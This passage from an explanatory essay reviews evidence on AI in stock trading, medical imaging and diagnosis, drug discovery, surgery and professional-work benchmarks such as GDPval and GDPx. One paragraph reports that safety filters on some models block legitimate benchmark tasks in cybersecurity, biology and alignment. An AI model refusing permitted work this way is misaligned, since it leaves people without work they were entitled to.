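In the simulation with hidden names, half of the models still beat the Chinese index. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues divided each return into a part that came from the market as a whole, a part from holding certain kinds of shares, and a remainder, called alpha. For example, if the market gains 10%, shares that have recently risen gain another 4%, and a fund holding only such shares gains 15%, the fund's alpha is 1%. Anyone could have earned the other 14% by buying all the shares in that group.

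Qwen3.6-Plus averaged a 70.3% return across its runs. The market accounted for 41.8 points of that and the kinds of shares Qwen held for 29.2, leaving an alpha of −0.7 points. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive alpha, at 0.2%, and the worst model's was −77.8%. Choosing the right kinds of shares may take some skill, but much older methods could do it too. A conventional model trained on past prices gained 87%, and its largest fall from a previous peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen.

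Zhu and colleagues gave the models only prices and trading volumes, leaving out the news, which language models should be good at reading. Wang included news, and active models tended to buy the shares with the most positive headlines. When Wang removed the headlines from the simulations of two models, their returns fell by an average of only 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

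None of Wang's 91 simulations, which also covered 2020 and 2022, produced a statistically significant alpha. A single run proves little, because the standard error was about 7.2% a year, and at that level an alpha of 2% a year would take about 52 years to reach two standard errors. Wang therefore also examined the 9,101 individual purchases and sales, using a large number of bets to reduce the noise, as Medallion seems to do. The shares the agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days, and the agents' choices overall were no better than random ones from the same industry. In the crash of 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the peak and 14% at the bottom, and they had bought back only part of their holdings by the end of June.

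Wang used small and medium-sized models, so the largest systems of late 2026 may do better. Language models have also had more success with the narrower question of earnings. Business Standard reports that in a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Earnings give better feedback than share prices, because hundreds of companies report every quarter and a correct forecast stays correct even when others make it too. But an investor profits from such a forecast only if the share price doesn't already reflect it, and the 68% would mean little if always predicting the more common direction worked about as well.

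The agents were more reliable at following instructions than at finding opportunities. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. It then held about 30 percentage points less in shares on average, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. An investor who already has a sound strategy could use such an agent to carry it out.

The public tests may underestimate what language models can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Business Standard that the same agents should do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knows of no AI trading program with a lasting edge. He expects that when one works, "you will not hear about it for a while", because its owners will earn more by keeping it secret.

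## How far has AI mastered medicine?

Most diseases don't change when a program learns to recognise them, so medicine lacks the competition that erodes a trader's advantage. But it involves at least five skills: reading images, diagnosing from the facts in a record, getting those facts from patients, choosing treatments and carrying out procedures. A biopsy or a later test can often show what was wrong with a patient, but no comparable test can show whether another treatment would have worked better.

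### Reading images

In November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

Neural networks quickly caught up with doctors on narrow tests. In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. American regulators have since cleared hundreds of programs for radiology, most of which look for one or a few findings in one type of scan.

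Radiology grew anyway. The journalist Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology, and that radiologists earned about 48% more than in 2015. She also cited a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

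The largest test of AI in this field is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading of mammograms by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that commercial software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and cut the reading work by 44%.

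Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers grow too slowly ever to harm them. The trial therefore mainly measured the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

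| Measure | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% in AusDoc's headline is the difference between 1.55 and 1.76, which could easily be chance because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than double reading, and the result just meets that standard.

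The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Based on the published rates, screening caught about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. About 82 more cancers appeared later in the AI group and 93 in the other group. So screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused trouble. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died.

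MASAI shows that a program can take over much of the second reader's work, but it doesn't show that the program could work alone, because a radiologist still read every scan. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in medicine and especially medical imaging, found none that works fully independently, from checking the quality of a scan to writing the report and arranging the next appointment.

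### Diagnosing from a written case

Medical exams usually present all the relevant facts at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested doctors and programs that had to ask for the facts, using 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and may then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

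A language model with access to the full case file answers questions, but reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the model invents a result that fits the case. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same care. Each test has a price, and each round of questions is charged as a $300 doctor's visit.

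Microsoft's own entry, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second chooses the tests that best distinguish them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests with little value, and the fifth checks the work for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without these roles, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered $3,431 of brain scans and other investigations, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO's questions covered hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

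| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, worked only on the 56 newest cases, and the best of them solved 41%. Microsoft had withheld these cases from its developers. Most of them had appeared after the models' training data ended, and the models did at least as well on them as on the older cases, so memorization can't explain the models' scores.

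The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. The researchers barred them from using language models. They also barred search engines, because the answers were online. All 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether a system with knowledge of every specialty should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

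In October 2026, *Science* published a revised study in which doctors could consult textbooks and the internet. The doctors solved 36.1% of the cases, compared with 83.2% for MAI-DxO running on GPT-5, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı*. On 325 cases from emergency department records, the doctors scored 46.8% and MAI-DxO scored 80.3%. The doctors therefore scored lower even with these resources, although the study still didn't include specialists or teams.

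Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from its underlying language model. Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone reached 78.9% on the journal cases. The five roles raised its accuracy by about four percentage points and saved roughly $3,000 per case. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they raised accuracy from 46% to almost 69%.

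Another *Science* paper, from April 2026, used the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. Reviewers compared diagnoses from a language model and two experienced physicians without knowing the source of each. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases at triage, when the least information was available, and the physicians in 50.0% and 55.3%. The model's lead over the better physician was only nine patients. However, the records had not been tidied for teaching, and Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026) that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department.

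### How a written case differs from a patient

Even a messy record is written after a doctor or nurse has looked at the patient, decided which complaints matter and translated "my chest feels funny" into medical language. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, makes this point about older tests in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

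Microsoft's simulation removes the summary but keeps other advantages of a written case. The simulated patient answers precisely, never forgets a medicine and has no reason to hide how much he drinks. The journal chose instructive cases, and every one ends in a definite diagnosis. None of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint that passes in a week, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often their system would find a disease that isn't there. That rate matters a great deal in general practice, where serious disease is rare and most alarms could be false, as they are with card fraud.

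With a real patient, a good interviewer can uncover some of the hidden information, but only by asking questions the patient understands and is willing to answer.

### Gathering information from patients

Google has tested this skill with AMIE, a language model set up to interview patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an appointment, while a physician watched on a shared screen, ready to step in. AMIE gave the patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss, and the clinic's doctor received the list and the conversation.

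The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. In three cases they added something for the patient, once because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians read each patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. Among the 98 patients who completed the study, AMIE's list of up to seven diseases included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. AMIE had ranked it among the first three in 75% of cases and first in 56%.

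Other physicians then rated the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing which came from AMIE. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. They did rate the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. AMIE had not examined the patients or seen their records.

The study was less demanding than ordinary practice. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded people who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or lacked a computer. Only 46 of the 98 final diagnoses rested on a test. The others were a doctor's best judgement, and most of the doctors who answered the survey had read AMIE's suggestions beforehand. If AMIE persuaded a doctor of a wrong diagnosis and the patient recovered anyway, the study would have counted AMIE as right. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in the untested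 cases. This could be because some of its errors were counted as correct, or because simple complaints are easier to diagnose and less likely to need a test.

A newer version of AMIE consults with patients by video. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes 300 consultations in which 15 actors played patients from 100 scripts. One part of the system talks, another plans what to find out next, and a third watches and listens for signs such as laboured breathing. Experienced physicians rated the system's history-taking, diagnosis and communication about as highly as those of ten primary care doctors, and rated it higher at noticing physical signs and guiding the patient through an examination.

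Consultations with actors make a fair comparison, because the AI and the doctors see the same patients and the right answer is in the script. But actors can't produce a real rash or an irregular heartbeat, and they know which details matter. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a randomised trial that Google is also running, with patients of Included Health, an American provider of online care. The trial should be more informative than either study.

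### When people use the models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested whether people who consult a model that diagnoses well also do well themselves. In this randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain, each participant read one of ten descriptions of an illness and had to decide what might be wrong and whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

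Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than the control group at this or at choosing where to seek care.

Participants left out symptoms when they described the case, and often didn't adopt a model's correct suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, and the model told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room. When the researchers replaced the participants with a second language model playing the patient, the success rate rose to about 61%. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore have greatly overestimated how well it works with people.

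The participants described someone else's illness from a page of text, and the three models dated from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. AMIE's results suggest that a system does much better when it leads the interview than when it waits for the user to decide what to mention.

Doctors don't automatically make better diagnoses when they use AI. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a meta-analysis in which language models raised doctors' accuracy only modestly. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved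 time but didn't make diagnoses more accurate. Doctors have to know when to overrule a program and when to defer to it, which is a separate skill from diagnosing.

A large study in Kenya had a better result. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, in a project with OpenAI. Some clinicians had a tool that automatically checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a likely serious mistake. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

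Those physicians judged the visits from the notes, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were about as likely as other patients to report feeling better afterwards. But most patients in primary care recover from minor illnesses whatever the clinician does, so an improvement in care would be hard to see in that figure. The clinicians also ignored many red signals until Penda's managers began coaching them in using the tool.

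### Why treatment gives weak feedback

Choosing a treatment is harder to score than naming a disease. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE and 21 primary care doctors managed 100 simulated patients over several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's decisions to be at least as good as the doctors', and more precise. The researchers had designed the cases around British treatment guidelines, which AMIE could look up. The study is good evidence that AMIE can apply existing guidelines, but it couldn't show whether real patients would have lived longer.

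To learn a better treatment than the one in the guideline, a program needs data on patients' outcomes, but a hospital's records never show how a patient would have done on the other treatment. Comparing patients who received a drug with patients who didn't can be badly misleading. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 15% in severe cases and from 2% to 1.5% in mild ones. A hospital has 1,000 patients of each kind and gives the drug to 800 of the severe cases and 200 of the mild ones. At those rates, 12.3% of the treated patients would die, compared with 5.6% of the untreated, so the drug would look harmful even though it lowers the death rate in both severe and mild cases.

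| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 120 deaths among 800 | 3 deaths among 200 | 123 among 1,000 |
| Without the drug | 40 deaths among 200 | 16 deaths among 800 | 56 among 1,000 |

The drug prevents a quarter of deaths in both groups, yet patients who received it died more than twice as often as those who didn't. A program can correct for this if the records state how severe each case was, but not if the doctor judged severity from the patient's colour and breathing and never wrote it down.

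Medical records also depend on which patients doctors chose to test. Suppose doctors send 200 of 1,000 patients with chest pain for heart tests and find 40 heart attacks. Of the 800 they send home, 16 are also having heart attacks, but only four of them return to the same hospital. The records therefore show a heart attack rate of 0.5% among untested patients, a quarter of the true 2%. A program trained on these records will learn to send similar patients home.

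The closest attempt to apply AlphaGo's kind of learning to treatment met these problems. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning on hospital records. Every four hours, the program chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and its reward depended on whether the patient survived. Patients died least often when their doctors had happened to give the doses the program recommended.

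That is encouraging but doesn't show that the program's doses saved anyone, since doctors may give those doses to patients who are easier to treat. Records that match a new strategy from beginning to end are also rare. If doctors make the program's choice half the time, and a patient's care involves ten such choices, only one record in 1,024 matches throughout, so a database of 20,000 patients would contain about 20 matches.

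### How many patients a trial needs

A randomised trial solves the problem of missing comparisons. If chance decides who gets a drug, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. The difficulty is the number of patients. To distinguish death rates of p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). Suppose that 10% of patients die with the standard treatment and 8% with a new one. Then

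n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200,

or 6,400 patients in all. A trial that recruits 100 patients a month would take more than five years, and would then have answered one question about one treatment. If the new treatment lowered the death rate only to 9%, each group would need about 13,500 patients.

By the same formula, MASAI was too small to settle whether AI support reduces interval cancers. It had about 53,000 women in each group, and would have needed almost 590,000 in each to detect a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 with the same power.

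Some treatments give much faster feedback. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a sensor that measures their blood sugar every five minutes and a pump that adjusts their insulin in response. Developers also have a good simulator, built at the universities of Virginia and Padua, which American regulators accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal tests of such systems. In a 2019 trial with 168 patients, Brown and colleagues found that an automated pump increased the share of time patients spent in the healthy range from 61% to 71%, while a control group stayed at 59%. The pump used conventional control methods, not a self-taught network, but its task has a number to keep within limits, quick results and a simulator, none of which is available in comparable quality for treating cancer or depression.

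### From protein shapes to drugs

Medicine's nearest parallel to Go is the laboratory problem of predicting a protein's shape from the chain of amino acids that forms it. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. The problem had been open for fifty years when DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it in 2020.

Protein structure prediction had a fixed target and reliable checks. Every two years, biologists hold a contest called CASP, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. A common score averages the percentages of a protein's amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). For example, percentages of 80, 92, 98 and 100 give a score of 92.5. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4, and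 the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

AlphaFold couldn't generate its own examples by self-play. It learned from 150,000 protein structures, which had taken biologists thirty to forty years to determine and were only just enough, according to Hassabis and Manyika. The developers added to this data by having AlphaFold predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins and training it further on its most confident predictions. Over the following year, DeepMind predicted the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science and made the predictions freely available.

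A protein's shape can help chemists design a molecule that attaches to it, but such a molecule is still far from being a drug. The protein has to matter to the disease. The molecule has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough and leave other proteins alone. Patients who take it must also do better than patients who don't, and showing that requires slow trials, which AlphaFold did not need.

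In a 2024 analysis, Jayatunga and colleagues counted AI-discovered molecules that had reached human trials. Of the 24 that had finished the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate of about 50%. Only ten had finished the second phase, which tests for signs that the drug works, and four of those succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. The numbers are small, but AI seems to help chemists more with making molecules that pass safety trials than with predicting which ones will work as treatments.

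The most advanced drug for which AI suggested both the target and the molecule is probably rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo had lost 20. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the drug still needs a much larger trial.

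Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has gone further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had worked better than both a placebo and an existing drug in two large final-phase trials, and that it planned to apply for approval. Zasocitinib's designers relied heavily on simulations of how molecules bind and used machine learning in a supporting role, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's owner set up to use AlphaFold to develop medicines, had not yet tested a drug in patients as of January 2026. Hassabis said that month that he expected its first trials by the end of the year.

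Other candidates have failed in the way drugs often do. In 2025, Recursion, a company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, dropped its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after early signs of benefit disappeared with longer treatment.

### Surgery

A surgeon at a console controls every movement of the instruments on the surgical robots in most hospitals. Some machines carry out a step on their own, such as reshaping the cornea with a laser, but they follow a plan that a doctor has approved and work on a part of the body that stays still or that the machine can track.

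Soft tissue is much harder because it stretches, slips and bleeds. In 2022 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot STAR had stitched together the ends of cut intestines in living pigs. STAR planned the stitches, and a person approved or occasionally corrected the plan. Three years later, another Johns Hopkins team trained a robot to imitate recordings of people performing the steps of a gallbladder removal. One network chose the next step and described it in words, and a second turned the description into movements. The robot clipped and cut the correct duct and artery in all eight gallbladders it attempted. It fixed several of its own mistakes but was slower than a surgeon.

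Those eight gallbladders came from dead pigs. Living patients bleed, and their organs move as they breathe. Developers can reproduce these conditions in simulators or live animals, but they can't let a robot learn from thousands of failed operations on people.

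## Do the same models do better where work is easier to check?

The results in engineering, finance and medicine mostly fit Wei's rule that AI learns easily checked tasks best, but they come from different systems. GPT-6 Astra redesigned the stent, specialised image software supported the Swedish radiologists, and various other language models traded shares. Any difference between fields could therefore be due only to the systems used. Several groups have avoided this problem by running the same models on work from many fields. The best scores in these tests range from 71% to less than 3%.

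### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, September 2025) contains 1,320 tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in which people work mostly at a computer, including financial analysts, lawyers, mechanical engineers and nurses, but not doctors. Each task is a request for a finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and usually comes with reference files. A professional needs an average of about seven hours per task.

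For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a model's product with the professional's and either chose the better one or called a tie. They weren't told who had made which, although some models' products revealed their source, as when Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025).

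Two graders of the same product agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If one product is always really better, the same calculation as for PRBench's experts implies that each grader picks it about 82% of the time, leaving ties aside. Grading errors would then pull every score towards 50%, and a model whose work was always worse would still win about 18% of its comparisons. But graders also considered style and layout, so in some cases neither product may have been better and the graders just had different tastes.

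On GDPval, the strongest models came closest to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade. Few people would call the work in these fields the easiest to check, so ease of checking can't be necessary for producing documents about as good as a professional's. Models can learn a lot about writing such documents by imitating existing ones. GDPval is less informative about superhuman skill, because a win doesn't show how much better the winning product was.

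*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a second test from the same autumn, gave AI agents projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, including many projects in design, architecture, video and game development. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of projects, a very different result from GDPval's, so human judges don't guarantee high scores. The projects differ from GDPval's in several ways, including their length and the software they require, and the two results don't show which difference mattered most.

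### Finding the context

A GDPval request contains all the information that the model needs. A manager asking for a sales forecast in this style would name the spreadsheet that holds last year's sales and mention that March includes a large one-off order. In an office, an analyst might find out about that order from an old email or a colleague, or might never hear of it and produce a neatly presented but wrong forecast. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people often have to work out what to do and where to find the facts. They also left out tasks that depend on conversation, private software or extensive unwritten knowledge.

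GDPval tested how much context matters by cutting its requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Because the model and the tasks stayed the same, this is better evidence about context than a comparison of two benchmarks. But the test covered only one model and an early version of the task set, and some of the decline may have come from graders who disliked the formatting.

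Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, went much further in June 2026 with AA-Briefcase. Its 91 tasks belong to projects lasting several weeks, and the facts are scattered across thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Weaker models overlooked whole files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be seen only by combining several sources, much as Astra missed Anna's tax deadline.

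### Eleven fields, and almost nothing in two of them

SemiAnalysis, a research company that publishes a newsletter on chips and AI, released the GDPx benchmark in November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, and agents normally have up to eight hours for each task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. Each model attempts every task three times, and its score is its average success rate per attempt, with every field counting equally.

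Claude Opus 5.5 came first on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard with 12.0%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and Astra with 9.6%. The post that introduced the test (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) also describes how the models did in most individual fields.

| Field | Best model |
|---|---|
| Chip design, hardware design, quantitative trading | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Software engineering, biology | Gemini 4 Carbon |
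| Materials science, improving AI systems | GPT-6 Astra |
| Cybersecurity | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Carbon, the only model above zero |
| Law | None; every model scored zero |

Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* gives the details for finance and law. If Opus scored zero in both, it averaged 14.7% (12.0 × 11 / 9) in the other nine fields. It therefore also failed most tasks in those fields, which include software engineering and chip design, where automatic checks are common.

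Safety filters affect some of the scores. Those on Opus and Astra sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the eleventh field. Without these three fields, Astra moves into first place, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 move ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo*. Kan and colleagues suspect that Carbon leads in biology because its filters are weaker.

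### How 71% and 12% can both be true

| Test | Where the context is | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | In the request and a few files | Graders like the work at least as much as a professional's | 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | In the client's brief and files | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| AA-Briefcase | Scattered over thousands of files | The work meets every criterion | 3% (June 2026) |
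| GDPx | In finance, among about 2,000 files | The attempt passes the task's checks | 12.0% (November 2026) |

AA-Briefcase and GDPx tested newer and generally stronger models than GDPval did, so their low scores don't mean that AI got worse. Hidden context and the standard for success each explain part of the difference. Surge AI's GDP.pdf test has 100 tasks based on documents from ten fields, including finance, healthcare and engineering. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 76.8% of the criteria on average, but only 25% of those answers met all the criteria for their task. As in Surge AI's tax assignments, an answer can be mostly right and still fail. The best all-or-nothing score has since risen to 33.4%, for Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis.

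A comparison with a professional is more forgiving, because work with a mistake can still win if the professional's work is worse. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. Most often, the experts found it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. An all-or-nothing rubric might fail much of the acceptable work, and presumably some professionals' work too. To interpret a score of 12%, we would need to know how often professionals pass the same tasks at the first attempt.

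GDPx also selects tasks that are hard for current models. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. Choosing hard tasks makes sense for measuring future progress, because a test that models already pass can't show further improvement. But it makes the scores a poor guide to which field is hardest.

Suppose a model can do 900 of 1,000 typical tasks in software and 500 of 1,000 in law. If the makers of a test keep only the tasks the model fails, they will have 100 software tasks and 500 legal ones, and the model will score zero in both fields. If they then add 20 software tasks that it can do, its software score rises to 17% while its law score stays at zero. The gap in scores comes entirely from those 20 added tasks and doesn't reflect the original 400-task difference between the fields.

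In GDPx, one company supplied the finance tasks, another supplied the legal tasks, and three contributed chip design tasks. Differences in scores between fields may therefore reflect how hard each supplier made its tasks. The suppliers are start-ups that sell training data to AI developers, according to Tamindir, so they have the same commercial interest in low scores as Surge AI. SemiAnalysis picked the fields for their commercial value and left out government, real estate and insurance, so GDPx doesn't cover a representative range of work.

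Each field also has few tasks, about 19 if they are evenly divided. A model that can do 12% of the tasks in a field would still fail all 19 about 9% of the time, so one model's zero in law is weak evidence that law is harder than the average field. When all 20 models in the test score zero, those tasks are clearly very hard, but other legal work may not be. Scale AI reports that GPT-5 Pro, which is older than the models in GDPx, scored 0.39 out of 1 in finance and 0.37 in law on the harder half of PRBench, where answers earn partial credit.

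### Fields that differ although every task has a check

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that includes only tasks with checkable results. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, which became 1,490 tasks in 55 subfields. The organisers would reject a request to design a game with monsters, because nobody can check the result objectively, but would accept a request to reproduce a particular game, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. In a machining task, the program scores the accuracy of the part only if the cutting tool avoids collisions.

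Scores differ a lot across these fields, which suggests that a checkable result is not enough to make a task easy for AI. Averaged over the programs through which they worked, and with partial credit included, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored about 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50–55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. The public set has 152 tasks in 13 industries, or about 12 per industry. If the scores of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average of 12 tasks has a standard error of about 12 points. The difference between education and mathematics is therefore probably real, but the one between law and agriculture may not be.

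Sun and colleagues think the models had far more practice with tools in fields close to programming. This fits Wei's rule better than it first seems to, because the rule is about training. An expert can make one education task checkable by supplying a finished example for the test, but developers would want thousands of checkable tasks for training, and these are much easier to get in software than in education. Ease of checking may therefore affect skill mainly by determining what models practise.

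Full success is much rarer than partial success here too. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.5, completed 24.0% of the public tasks. Sun and colleagues divided these tasks into three levels, based partly on what current agents can do.

| Level | Tasks | Fully correct | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

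A few tasks belong to more than one level. The middle level is the most useful for judging AI overall, because it includes at least one task from every subfield. The other two mainly contain tasks that agents can partly do or can hardly do at all, so their scores partly follow from how the levels were defined. On a later version of the benchmark, with 122 tasks, the best result listed on Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* page is 25%. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beats Fable 5 by 11.4 points on Agents' Last Exam, even with only a medium amount of reasoning.

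Sun and colleagues also examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.7. In about three-quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach, often because it lacked specialist knowledge. For example, it would write a quick script where an expert would use software designed for the job. Checking the agent's work at the end of a task doesn't give it that knowledge, though training on many such tasks might.

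### Correcting for the length of the task

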